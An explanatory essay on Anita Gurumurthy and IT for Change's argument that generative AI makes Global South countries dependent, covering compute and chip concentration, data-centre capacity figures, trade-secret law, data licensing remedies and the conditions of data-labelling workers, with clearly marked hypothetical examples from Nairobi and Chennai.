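# Anita Gurumurthy on Generative AI and the Dependency of the Global South

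## Who Anita Gurumurthy is and where her argument is set out

Anita Gurumurthy is an Indian researcher and campaigner on the politics of digital technology. She is a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru that works on development and digital technologies. Since 2023 she has argued that generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) makes poorer countries dependent on a few foreign firms. In her view, these countries supply data, labour and natural resources to an industry that keeps its profits and makes its decisions elsewhere.

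She comes to the subject from development politics and feminism. Internet Policy Review's author profile *Anita Gurumurthy* links IT for Change to "Southern critiques of mainstream development" and credits her with more than twenty years of feminist work. She therefore writes much more about who owns the data and who does the work than about whether a given model is accurate.

Most of her public posts are advisory. IT for Change lists her roles on the UN Secretary-General's 10-Member Group on technology facilitation, the High Level Committee of NetMundial+10 (a Brazil-led internet governance process) and a Paris Peace Forum working group on algorithmic governance. According to IT for Change's *G20 T20* page, she has also co-led a sub-theme on regulating emerging technologies in the T20, a think-tank network that advises the G20 group of large economies. She sits on the board of the ETC Group,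 a campaigning organisation that later helped to convene one of the meetings described below.

### What she argued before ChatGPT

Much of the argument is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In February 2020 Gurumurthy gave the keynote at the AI, Ethics and Society conference, a meeting of two of the main computing associations. She said that governing AI would require new frameworks for data ownership, data sovereignty and economic democracy, according to *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, IT for Change's running list of its AI work.

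In March 2020, Gurumurthy published two essays on the website openDemocracy. In the first, which the online magazine Bot Populi republished, she compared the accumulation of data to the accumulation of capital. She argued that countless people produce data together but a few firms own it, and that these firms keep gathering more in the hope that some unforeseen connection will prove profitable. Her main example came from IT for Change's research on online travel platforms. Hike operators in the Himalayas who had once run their own businesses had become small contractors at a platform's disposal. In her view, a technical fix would not undo this because a bug had not caused it, and audits of algorithms for bias or transparency "may only go so far". She also criticized governments in the South for claiming sovereignty over data while signing "AI partnerships" that gave multinational firms easy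 access to their citizens' records.

The second essay, openDemocracy's *How to make AI work for people and planet*, proposed four criteria for judging AI. "Sustainable datafication" means limits on how much data firms extract and how closely they profile people. "Economic democracy" means room in the market for small producers. "Multiple value imaginaries" means support for projects in fields such as public health or farming that may never turn a profit. "Nested sovereignty" means that individuals, communities, cities and nations would hold overlapping rights in data. In the full text, which Bot Populi reprinted, people with a rare disease could claim their collective health information, and a city could claim the data on its water use. She wanted an international covenant on data rights to unite these criteria.

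Generative AI changed the emphasis of Gurumurthy's argument more than its structure. In 2020 the dominant firm in her account was the online marketplace, and the raw material was the record of what people did there. She mentioned computing power only in passing. By October 2023 she had a longer list of complaints, which she gave when the journalist Sally Burch interviewed her and Nandini Chami, IT for Change's deputy director. The answers on ChatGPT are attributed to Gurumurthy and the one on copyright to Chami.

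Gurumurthy put the environmental harm of large models first and called it the greatest threat. She then raised the psychological harm to workers who screen violent text, and the prospect that poorer countries would stay stuck in the low-value parts of the economy, which she called "a neo-colonial economic future". She also said that generative AI threatens to absorb public knowledge "without any licensing obligations to share/return to society", a charge the 2020 essays had made only in general terms. She compared the moment to Gutenberg's printing press and said that AI could enlarge human creativity, but she objected to the financial logic that now directs it.

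### The basic terms, and one chatbot from chip to user

The Global South is the political grouping of poorer and formerly colonised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. China fits this grouping imperfectly. Gurumurthy's texts usually group China with the United States as powers that dominate AI, though they also describe China as a target of American export controls.

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others then adapt to many uses. A United Nations University working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, gives GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples. Gurumurthy told Burch that the world should refocus on "foundational rather than generative AI", which could be mistaken for a reference to foundation models. She went on to describe local diagnostic and predictive tools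 for farmers and herders, which are close to the opposite of a general-purpose foundation model.

Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud services needed to train and run a model. The AI value chain is the series of steps from minerals, chips and data through labelling and training to deployment, and how the earnings are split among the participants.

An invented case shows how these fit together. A clinic in Nairobi wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions.

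1. Mines supply metals, and factories turn them into chips to the design of a foreign company.
2. A cloud company buys the chips and installs them in a data centre, which uses land, electricity and water wherever it stands.
3. An AI developer rents that capacity and trains a foundation model on text from books and the web, some of it written by Kenyans.
4. Data workers, some of them perhaps also in Nairobi, label examples, rate the model's answers and filter out abuse.
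5. A Kenyan start-up adapts the model to the clinic's needs and pays the developer a fee each time a patient asks something.

The clinic pays the start-up, the start-up pays the developer, and the developer pays the cloud company, which has already paid for the chips. Kenya supplies text, labour and customers, but most of these payments leave the country. If the developer doubles its price or withdraws the model, the start-up has to accept that or rebuild on another model. A country is in structural dependency when the whole country is in that position and can neither replace nor control what it buys. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would spare the start-up the developer's fee, but the start-up would still need chips to run the model on. This example doesn't show how much of the benefit stays in Nairobi as wages, profit and better care, and Gurumurthy's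 conclusion depends heavily on that.

### The documents and who signed them

Gurumurthy sets out her argument across speeches, submissions and reports, many of them collective, and no single book or paper contains all of it. Not everything that IT for Change publishes is her own statement.

*Reframing AI Governance through a Political Economy Lens* (Gurumurthy and Bharthur, 2023) is the earliest of the main texts. Deepti Bharthur had co-written an article on AI and development with Gurumurthy in 2018. Their September 2023 paper was a response to a call from the UN technology envoy's office before the first meeting of the UN's advisory body on AI. It builds on a roundtable that IT for Change and the Transnational Institute held in Amsterdam that June, so it includes other people's ideas as well as Gurumurthy and Bharthur's.

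Gurumurthy is the sole author of the speech she gave in Mexico City in June 2024. According to IT for Change, she spoke at a meeting on the political economy of AI, organised by the Global Fund for a New Economy, and described how the spread of AI was affecting businesses and public services in the Global South.

In the same month, IT for Change sent two policy briefs to the T20 under Brazil's G20 presidency. *Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies* asked the G20 for guidelines on computing resources. *Private Algorithms and Public Interest*, a joint submission with the organisation Data Privacy Brasil, dealt with firms that use trade-secret law to withhold data. A further brief, *The Invisible Layer*, followed in November 2025 and dealt with the workers who label data and check model outputs. IT for Change presents all of them as institutional work and names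 no individual authors, so it is safest to attribute them to the organisations. Gurumurthy's T20 post does not establish whether she wrote them, because she served on the task force on digital transformation and *The Invisible Layer* went to the one on trade and investment.

Her remarks at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 are a better source for what she supports. At a session that IT for Change ran with UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, she set out what she calls "Local AI". Its elements were energy-efficient computing, fair rules for data, algorithms that respect different kinds of knowledge, and economic policies that encourage community-driven innovation.

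That programme grew into "Regenerative AI", or Regen AI, IT for Change's name for an alternative based on local economies, public value and ecological limits. *Towards Regenerative AI* (Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya, 2026) is a report on a two-day dialogue held in Bengaluru in the autumn of 2025. More than sixty people took part. IT for Change partnered with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and the European Commission supported the event. Gurumurthy helped design the event and reviewed the report, but she is not one of its three authors. She co-signed the introduction with them on behalf of IT for Change, and it is the fullest recent statement of the diagnosis to carry her name. The later chapters summarise what participants said, and the report includes a warning that those listed as participants do not necessarily agree with every position.

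The report came out in the same month as the India AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in 2023. IT for Change records that Gurumurthy spoke at several events around the summit, including a plenary panel on the Global South's leadership in AI governance and an Ada Lovelace Institute event on how a multilateral agreement could enforce limits on AI.

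In March 2026, Bot Populi published *AI regulation talk*, a polemical history of the summits and of American pressure on countries that try to regulate technology firms. IT for Change lists an essay from the same month on the same subject as *A Brief History of Global AI Governance*, by Gurumurthy and Chami. These are almost certainly the same piece, because the published text includes a chart with nearly the same name as the listed title and its writers use "we" throughout. It is best read as joint work, and it is angrier than the Regen AI introduction but consistent with it.

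The latest document, from April 2026, is the least directly her own work. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) reports on a roundtable held in New Delhi during the summit. Shobhit S. and Sanjay both work at IT for Change, and they designed the roundtable with Gurumurthy and Chami. The organisers included the ETC Group, on whose board Gurumurthy sits, so the brief is weak evidence that people outside her circle share her view. It does supply terms that her side of the debate now uses. A baseline is a condition that AI production must meet, for instance on labour or ecological damage, and a firm or government crosses a redline when it breaches that condition. Most other proposals for red lines concern forbidden uses of AI, such as weapons of mass destruction, but the brief also applies the term to how AI is made.

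### The argument in four steps

Taken mainly from the texts that Gurumurthy signed, the argument runs as follows.

1. **A few firms control what AI requires.** In the Regen AI introduction, Gurumurthy and her co-authors attribute to a small number of companies "near-unilateral control" over data, compute, cloud platforms and the development of models. They expect this to reinforce itself, because early advantages bring in more data and investors favour whoever promises to capture the market. The step would weaken if newcomers could enter cheaply, for example with small or open-weight models.

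2. **Countries without these resources become dependent.** They adopt systems that others have designed, and the same introduction adds that dependency narrows the regulation and industrial policy that seem feasible to them. Buying from abroad is not enough to prove this, since a buyer with several sellers to choose from is in a far better position than a buyer with one. Nor do the authors think the outcome is fixed. They point to partial successes in India and Brazil with digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems, such as Brazil's payment service Pix, that serve a whole economy.

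3. **Value flows out.** The March 2026 essay describes the South as a testing ground whose data, labour and natural resources end up in "the coffers of Big Tech". This is the step that most needs numbers. Every importing country sends money abroad, and the charge of extraction holds only if what leaves is worth more than what users, workers and local firms gain, or if those who supply the inputs had no real power to bargain over them.

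4. **Voluntary rules leave all of this in place.** Gurumurthy and Chami write of the "limits of corporate volunteerism" and want binding global rules. Two separate complaints are at work here. One is that companies can ignore promises that nobody enforces. The other, which Shobhit S. and Sanjay state more clearly, is that most AI governance deals with risky uses and leaves ownership and the division of earnings alone. A law can answer the first complaint without touching the second. The March essay calls the European Union's AI Act "a silver lining", yet that law sorts AI systems by risk and would not change who owns the chips or who earns from the Nairobi chatbot.

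## Control of computing power and models, and the case for public infrastructure

The start-up behind the Nairobi chatbot had to accept its supplier's terms or rebuild on another model. Gurumurthy and her colleagues blame that weakness mainly on the concentration of computing power. Shobhit S. and Sanjay give the fullest account of how that concentration works in their brief on the New Delhi roundtable.

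### How concentration turns into dependency

The argument starts with the cost of training a leading language model, which takes millions of dollars' worth of computing that only well-funded companies can afford. Companies also employ most of the people who know how to train one. Shobhit S. and Sanjay cite a Financial Times report that more than two in three AI researchers now work for private companies, up from fewer than half in 2001. They add that global firms absorb much of the AI talent India is known for.

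A company that can afford the computing has little choice of chip supplier. Large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations at once. Wai Sit Si Thou of UNCTAD said at the June 2025 session on Local AI that Nvidia makes 90% of them (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies*, 2025). Developers write for these chips with Nvidia's own software, CUDA, and would have to rework and retest their programs to use a competitor's chips. Shobhit S. and Sanjay describe this as bundling that locks customers in. Their source is a news report about antitrust allegations, which doesn't show that Nvidia broke any law, though switching would take work either way.

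An AI developer without its own data centres also needs a cloud company. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so part of that investment could return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. Shobhit S. and Sanjay describe such deals as a circular flow of capital and argue that exclusive contracts keep rivals from getting chips, data and large customers. Microsoft's exclusivity did end, but OpenAI is an enormous customer, and a small firm in Chennai or Nairobi has far less bargaining power.

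Governments can tax foreign digital services, require companies to keep data in the country, or favour domestic suppliers in public purchasing, but pressure not to do so helps keep them dependent. In the March 2026 essay in Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami say that since February 2025 the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that regulate American digital companies. They say that Washington pressed India to give up digital service taxes, data localisation and controls on cross-border data flows in return for a trade deal. They also read the 2025 tariffs on Brazil as an attack on its platform regulation and on Pix. Gurumurthy and Chami overstate the role of technology policy in the tariffs, because Washington also gave other reasons, including the prosecution of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro and India's purchases of Russian oil.

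Participants in the Bengaluru dialogue told Shobhit S. and colleagues that digital trade agreements can stop a state from demanding local content or technology transfer, and that governments competing for foreign investment hesitate to set any conditions.

### An Indian-language model, layer by layer

Suppose a company in Chennai wants to build a Tamil model so that Tamil speakers do not have to rely on an American chatbot. It rents 500 GPUs from a foreign cloud company for 30 days, or 360,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this costs $1.08 million.

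| Layer | Who controls it | Who earns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and CUDA | Nvidia, within American export rules | Nvidia and its manufacturers, through the price the cloud company pays |
| Cloud, during training | The foreign cloud company | The cloud company, which collects the $1.08 million |
| Tamil text and speech | Whoever gathered it, seldom the people who produced it | Mostly the model's owner |
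| The trained model | The Chennai company | The Chennai company, through fees from users |
| Cloud, once the service runs | The foreign cloud company | The cloud company again, for as long as people use the model |

Shobhit S. and colleagues report participants' criticism of "Indic AI models", which was aimed at this kind of project. The participants thought many such efforts put an Indian brand and Indian data on top of foreign cloud services, chips or proprietary designs, which changes the provider but not who is in control. They named no model and gave no accounts, so their criticism is a plausible illustration rather than a finding. They made a similar complaint about domestic platforms, where an Indian monopoly may simply replace an American one.

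Judging by the table, the criticism seems half right. The Chennai company owns its trained model and can move it to another cloud if its provider raises prices. The Nairobi start-up can't do that because it pays for each answer from somebody else's model. But most other clouds also run on Nvidia's chips, so moving would usually change the Chennai company's provider without ending its dependence on Nvidia, shown in the top row of the table.

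### What the figures on compute measure

Gurumurthy and Chami write in Bot Populi that "it is not possible for the majority world to play catch-up". They support this with two figures but give no source for either.

One claim is that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. The figure appears in the property firm Knight Frank's *Data centres are a growing investment opportunity in Africa* (2021), which credits the consultancy Xalam Analytics. It is still true, as the Africa Data Centres Association put the share at 0.6% in its 2026 report, according to Mzekandaba's *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (2026). The same report lists 360 megawatts in use, 238 under construction and 656 planned, according to Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026). Even if developers finish every project, the association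 expects Africa's share to stay about the same, because the rest of the world is building too.

*Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026) reports a higher count of 500 to 600 megawatts from Guy Zibi, Xalam's managing partner. If 360 megawatts is 0.6% of the world's total, that total is about 60 gigawatts, and Zibi's count would put Africa's share between 0.8% and 1%. The claim holds on both counts, though barely on Zibi's.

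Data-centre capacity is a poor measure of AI compute, however, because most data centres cannot handle AI work. Only two of Kenya's 19 listed data centres are suitable, according to TechTrendsKE's *Kenya’s AI Ambition Runs Up Against The Limits Of Its Own Infrastructure*, and only one of Nigeria's 22. Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres but only 0.2% of its computing power, a speaker said in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*. The World Bank found that high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers in June 2025. The essay's figure therefore probably understates the gap in AI compute. Reliable counts are still scarce, and Manouan (2026) presents an interactive map of Africa's AI-ready systems as the first open-source attempt to bring the data together.

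The other figure is that a single GPU can cost 60–75% of GDP per head in some countries. The upper end matches *Bridging the new digital divide*, where GSMA, the mobile industry's association, gives 75% for Kenya and 69% for Senegal. GSMA doesn't say which GPU it means, but Kenya's GDP per head is roughly $2,000, so the chip costs about $1,500, the price of a top gaming card. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip widely used to train large models, sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

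The figure describes what a student or a very small firm would need for experiments. Training a foundation model costs far more. Renting one H100 in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, according to a price tracker quoted by allAfrica. Thirty days of continuous use would cost almost $9,800, nearly five times Kenya's annual GDP per head, and serious training needs hundreds of these chips. According to UNDP, only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs.

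### Why hosting data centres does not bring control

More data centres in Africa would raise the 1% figure, but that alone would not reduce dependency. The owner of a data centre decides who may rent it, at what price and for what purpose. The host country supplies land, electricity and water. In her co-signed introduction to the report by Shobhit S. and colleagues, Gurumurthy says that governments often add tax exemptions and fast approvals. Participants in the dialogue said that the sites create few jobs and compete with farms and households for water, often where it is already scarce.

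Electricity is the tightest limit. Rwanda can generate about 406 megawatts, so one 100-megawatt AI facility would take about a quarter of the national supply (allAfrica says nearly a third, but its own figures work out to a quarter). The Africa Data Centres Association also calls power the main obstacle to new sites, ahead of fibre connections. One suggestion in the allAfrica article is to put small data centres next to solar or geothermal plants instead of waiting ten years for a better grid.

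Host countries have some power over the data centres built on their territory. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly revoked the permit for a Google data centre in Santiago, a case that Shobhit S. and Sanjay cite. They want this kind of scrutiny before approval, with full assessments of land, water and energy use, the consent of affected communities, and refusal of projects that would divert essential resources without a public purpose. These rules would protect Santiago's water, but giving a Chilean university computing time would require a separate condition in the permit or the tax deal.

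The complaints that the South has too few data centres and that data centres harm it are in some tension, but considering who owns the data centres mostly resolves it. The World Economic Forum lists a plan by Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, to install 12,000 Nvidia GPUs. More of the rent from these would stay in Africa than if an American company owned them, though they would need just as much power and the chips would still come from Nvidia.

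### Shared computing, local models and market rules

The boldest remedy is an AI version of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states jointly fund machines that none of them could afford alone. The participants in Bengaluru wanted joint public research on AI that no company would own, according to Shobhit S. and colleagues. But at the Local AI session, Thou and Abhishek Singh, who represented the Indian government, wanted a pool of computing power that poorer countries and small firms could use. A pool would cut the Chennai company's cloud bill, and joint research might also give the company a publicly owned model to start from.

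Neither version includes a budget, a site or a rule for deciding whose work runs first, and a project called a "CERN for AI" would not necessarily benefit the South. For example, *CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that "puts Europe back on the map".

Funding is the obvious difficulty. Gurumurthy and Chami note in Bot Populi that a UN report proposed a global AI fund in September 2024, and they complain that rich countries have since gone back on their development finance commitments while technology companies offer charity instead. OpenAI's nonprofit fund of July 2025 was worth $50 million, less than 0.5% of what Microsoft had put into OpenAI. The Bengaluru participants proposed taxing AI profits and spending the proceeds on shared infrastructure, with conditions on public benefit. However, American trade negotiators have tried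 to stop other countries from taxing foreign technology companies.

IT for Change asked for less in its June 2024 brief to the T20. The brief called for G20 guidelines on computing resources, including commitments to "open compute" and a thorough assessment of environmental impacts. Guidelines would not provide any chips, and the T20 can only advise, but the G20 is attractive because both the United States and China belong to it.

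India already has a working programme, though it is more modest than a CERN. Singh told the session in June 2025 that private companies provide the GPUs and the government pays almost 40% of the cost, so that researchers, start-ups and other firms pay less than a dollar per GPU-hour. The Chennai company's bill would fall from $1.08 million to at most $360,000, and the government would add up to $240,000. That may decide whether a small company can build its model. But the compute would still be private, and the full $600,000 would go to a provider that has to buy chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

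At that session, Gurumurthy herself proposed "local AI", which would reduce the need for compute. She asked whether it differs from localising AI, which could mean no more than adapting a foreign system to a new market, and left the question open. Thou added UNCTAD's advice to build tools that work offline, since a third of the world's people lack internet access, to keep the interface simple, and to use data that communities have gathered themselves. Rwanda may not have enough Swahili data to train a model, she said, but the countries of East Africa could pool theirs. After rejecting "the unified global system", Gurumurthy also questioned whether her own programme was feasible, asking, in the transcript on Digital Watch, "are these smaller autonomous systems even possible?"

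The market rules that Shobhit S. and Sanjay propose go after the lock-in directly:

- **Access.** Companies, public bodies and researchers would get compute, large datasets and skilled people on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Exclusive control that keeps newcomers out would be forbidden.
- **Competition.** Regulators would set limits in advance instead of waiting for abuse. They would ban exclusive dealing, bundling, purchases of start-ups to remove future rivals, and companies favouring their own products.
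- **Procurement.** Public buyers would put long-term domestic capacity ahead of convenience, and governments would not adopt AI in ways that entrench dependency without building skills at home.

A competition authority in Nairobi can't make Nvidia separate its chips from CUDA, and it couldn't have undone Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. The access and competition rules therefore depend mostly on American, European and Chinese regulators, or on many smaller countries acting together. Every government buys software, though, so a ministry can use procurement to insist on a copy of the model, the right to change cloud companies and training for its staff. These terms will raise the price, and a poor country may reasonably prefer a cheaper service now.

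### Open models, falling prices and American controls

The strongest evidence against the dependency argument is that capable models are now free to download. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading closed ones by some months. Our Chennai company could take one and train it further on Tamil text for a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. It would pay no fee per answer, and nobody could take its copy away.

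Using a model of a given ability also costs far less than it did when ChatGPT came out, and many uses that a clinic or school could not have afforded then are now cheap. Gurumurthy would presumably reply, as she did about efficient chips at the Local AI session, that the industry uses the savings to build larger models. That is a good point about energy but a weaker one about access, since the clinic saves money whatever the industry does.

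Gurumurthy and Bharthur already doubted open models in their 2023 paper, citing Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), who found in *Open (For Business)* that "open" was often closer to marketing than to a technical description. They weakened the passage by listing OpenAI and Anthropic among open-source developers, when both companies kept the parameters of their leading models private. A later T20 brief, Open Future's *Democratizing AI* (2024), recommended open-source AI but drew on *Open (For Business)* to argue that concentrated infrastructure limits what it can achieve.

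That narrower point still holds despite the error, because a downloaded model needs chips to run and its user depends on someone else to release the next one. It gives less support to the broader claim that countries without their own foundation models have no real choice, since they can choose from several free ones.

American export controls are better evidence for Gurumurthy's side. According to the March 2026 essay in Bot Populi, the US Commerce Department blacklisted Chinese companies in September 2025 to keep them from acquiring advanced American technology. China responded by controlling exports of rare earth minerals, which American chipmakers need, and the two governments later agreed a truce. The United States could refuse chips to Kenya too, and Kenya has no comparable export to withhold in response. But Washington has aimed its controls mainly at China, so they are stronger evidence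 that it can cut countries off than that the controls have harmed the poorer countries Gurumurthy has in mind.

The controls could also slow the supply of free models. Chinese developers have trained many of theirs on Nvidia chips, and a company that cannot get enough chips may release new models less often. Copies that people have already downloaded would keep working. Free models are the best counter-argument to the claim of dependency, but the supply of new ones depends partly on American policy.

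### Whether catching up is the aim

Shobhit S. and Sanjay's demand that states build domestic capability in data, compute and model development can make sense even if those states cannot catch up with the most advanced models. Those models keep improving, and about 75% of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. No programme described here would let Kenya or even India match that soon. A fixed level of ability is a more realistic goal, because the cost of reaching it drops every year. Gurumurthy and Chami seem to accept something like this in Bot Populi when they write that excluded countries need to reach "another place" on their own terms.

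Small local models fit that aim for some purposes. Shobhit S. and colleagues mention cases where locally gathered vocabulary improved dialect recognition and communities' corrections reduced land-use classification errors, but they don't name the cases or give measurements. A tool for one crop or one dialect can run on modest hardware and may serve its users better than a general chatbot. In scientific research or defence against cyberattacks, a small model is a poor substitute for the best one available, which a competitor or opponent may have.

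Small models are also often smaller versions or adaptations of large ones, so they rarely end dependence on foreign developers. They can make that dependence less immediate. A country that stores good open-weight models and owns enough chips to run them still relies on foreigners for improvements, but not for daily service, as it would if it rented everything. India's subsidy could support this safer arrangement if it paid for some publicly owned machines as well as rented computing time.

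## Data and labour from the Global South, and what is owed for them

Besides chips, the Chennai company needs Tamil text and speech to train on, and people to label them. Poorer countries already have the data and the workers. Gurumurthy objects that these countries have little say over either and earn too little from them.

### How data becomes a company's property

In her Mexico City speech of June 2024, Gurumurthy objected that the law treats data as a commodity and as private by default. Whoever collects data can therefore keep it, and trade-secret law lets them deny others access to it. The people who produced the data have only their consent, which the law reduces to a contract between one person and one company.

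A bus passenger in Nairobi can stop an app from recording her trips, but her refusal would barely change the company's map of how the whole city travels, which it builds from a million passengers' trips. The map is the valuable part, and no contract gives the passengers a joint say over it or the city a copy.

Gurumurthy also argued that the taking of traditional knowledge, such as songs, farming methods and medicinal recipes, is only part of a wider taking of data. Shobhit S. and colleagues, whose report she reviewed, reason that AI developers put folklore and oral histories into training data without consent or credit, but do the same with personal, community and behavioural data. This argument extends her 2020 complaint about data to culture. A special right for traditional knowledge would protect medicinal recipes but leave companies holding other data, such as the map of Nairobi.

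"Taking" is an awkward word for copying, because singers still have their song after someone copies it. The word fits the Nairobi map best, since the company keeps everyone else from using the map. Text on the open web stays available to others, so the Chennai company can collect the same Tamil pages as OpenAI. The complaint about web text is that developers profit from it and return nothing, which calls for a different remedy.

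### The case against trade secrets

Gurumurthy dealt with locked-up data more fully in *Private Algorithms And Public Interest*, one of the June 2024 briefs to the T20. The published abstract lists her as an author with Sen and Rielli, although IT for Change's list does not name her. The three point out that nobody can patent data and that copyright covers little of it, so companies turn to trade secrets. To qualify, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it so. Unlike a patent, the protection has no end date.

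The three authors see two harms. Many companies each hold a fragment of data that would be far more useful combined, so everyone underuses it. Secrecy also keeps people from challenging decisions about them. Their example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after seeing his score from a program that predicts reoffending. Loomis couldn't learn how the program had reached the score because its developer claimed that was a trade secret. The T20 brief overstates the score's role by attributing the sentence to it, since Wisconsin's Supreme Court found that the judge had other grounds. The secret was also a formula rather than a dataset, so the case is a better argument for opening up algorithms than for sharing data.

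Gurumurthy and her co-authors want courts and parliaments to stop extending trade secret protection to non-personal and aggregate data, and to grant access for research, freedom of information and welfare services. They also want competition authorities to examine whether companies use secrecy to protect a dominant position, and the G20 to propose a global framework for data at the UN.

They don't estimate the cost, though companies would lose part of their advantage and governments would have to hire people who can use the data. They expect companies to threaten to leave and hope local firms would then fill the gap, which seems plausible in India but less so in Rwanda. Their most encouraging case is Lagos, where Uber first refused to share trip data with the state government and later agreed. This happened without any reform of international trade-secret law, which suggests that a big city's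 power over who may operate there can be enough.

The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford warns that some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code, and recommends removing or rewriting those clauses. According to *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024), the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, has no clear list of exceptions for trade secrets. A country can therefore write its own exceptions but can't be sure they would survive a challenge.

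Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, share the aim of informing the public but think that excluding whole areas from trade-secret law would create uncertainty, cover too much and still fail. A loose exemption for trade secrets in disclosure laws could also defeat the purpose of those laws, because companies have claimed secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and even the diversity of their workforce, as Lawfare points out.

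In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that withholds the explanation of an automated decision as a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the affected person's interest in an explanation. This rule would have helped Loomis, but it would not help a start-up get the Nairobi trip data.

### Licences, time limits and a duty to give back

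Gurumurthy's side has three other remedies for data, and each suits a different kind.

Under **collective licensing**, which is already used in music, one organisation represents many rights holders, sells developers a single licence to all their work, and shares out the fees. If an organisation sold a licence for $1 million on behalf of 100,000 Tamil writers, each would get $10 before administrative costs, so a fund for digitising Tamil libraries might do more good. Courts could enforce the licence wherever copyright law requires permission for training. But oral traditions often have no identifiable author, so a community would need a new legal right before it could license them. The Chennai company would also have to pay, and could afford the fee less easily than OpenAI unless small developers paid a lower rate.

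**Conditional access with time limits** suits data that a government already holds. Kenya's health ministry could let a developer use hospital scans for two years, only to build a diagnostic tool. The ministry would pay for staff to clean the records, remove names and check how the developer used them. It could enforce the terms itself by cutting off access, which makes this the most practical of the three for a poor country. But the trained model would still work after the two years, so the ministry would have to bargain over it in advance, for example by requiring a free copy for public hospitals.

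**A duty to give back** would apply to shared pools, such as the East African collection of Swahili data that Thou suggested. A developer who used the pool and corrected 10,000 transcriptions would have to return the corrections. Some open-source software licences already work this way, requiring anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to share the changes. Developers would lose exclusive use of their improvements, so some would choose not to use the pool. The pool's managers could sue anyone who broke the terms, but only if they discovered the breach.

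Both the licence and the duty to give back depend on knowing what developers trained on, which they seldom reveal exactly. California has required them to publish high-level information about their training data since January 2026. According to The Legal Quorum's *Trade Secrets vs AI*, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged that law in federal court as an unconstitutional taking of its trade secrets. Gurumurthy's attack on trade secrets therefore matters for these two remedies as well as for access to Uber's data.

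### A labelling job from the developer to the worker

Data workers labelled examples and rated answers for the Nairobi chatbot. *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024), a brief by International Labour Organization (ILO) staff, describes AI development as a loop in which workers prepare the data, engineers build a model, and workers check what it does before the next round.

Suppose an AI developer needs labels on a million photographs. It hires a data company and sets the price, the deadline and the acceptable error rate. The data company posts the job on its own platform or passes it to an outsourcing firm, which may use a smaller subcontractor. A worker in Nairobi eventually labels the photographs by drawing boxes around pedestrians. If her pay doesn't arrive, the subcontractor can blame the outsourcing firm, and the developer can answer that it never employed her. She may not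 know whom to ask. Du and Okolo (2025) report in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* that Kenyans labelling data on the Remotasks platform did not know that it belonged to the American company Scale AI.

The developer has the most influence over a data worker's conditions and the least legal responsibility for them. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reached much the same conclusion from expert interviews and consultations in Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia, reporting that accountability disappears in the layers of subcontracting. Runyon (2025) adds that buyers' deadlines push workers into overtime, so even a well-meaning subcontractor may have little room to treat them better.

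Contracts make the labour supply chain harder to see. Shobhit S. and Sanjay write that companies seldom make clear whether data workers are employees or freelancers, and that confidentiality clauses discourage them from organising. Some moderators in Kenya and Nigeria have had to use European data-protection law to get copies of contracts their employers had never given them.

### Eleven women on Mechanical Turk

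Gurumurthy's own research on this work predates ChatGPT. *The Macro Frames of Microwork* (2021), which she wrote with Khawla Zainab and Sadhana Sanjay for IT for Change, studies Indian women on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Clients there post small tasks, such as tagging images, and workers anywhere compete for them. Clients can reject finished work without paying for it. At the time, Indians could do tasks on the platform but not post them.

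The researchers posted a short survey on the platform, paying a dollar for each response. They got 51 responses, some of them duplicates and some from men posing as women. They found five interviewees this way and six more through workers' contacts and online groups. The 11 women were between 17 and 41, most had degrees, and all but one came from Tamil Nadu. Each spoke by phone for 35 minutes to an hour.

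Many of the women worked at night, when American clients post most tasks, after a day of cooking and looking after relatives. All of them had less work after the pandemic began. One woman said she used to make $100 a week from two hours a day and now made $20–30 from six or seven. If she worked every day, her pay fell from about $7 an hour to between 40 and 70 cents. Her monthly figures don't quite match these, probably because she was estimating from memory, but they also show a drop of more than 75%. The women feared account suspension even more. One knew 20 to 25 people who had lost their accounts since the pandemic began, and Amazon had restored two or three.

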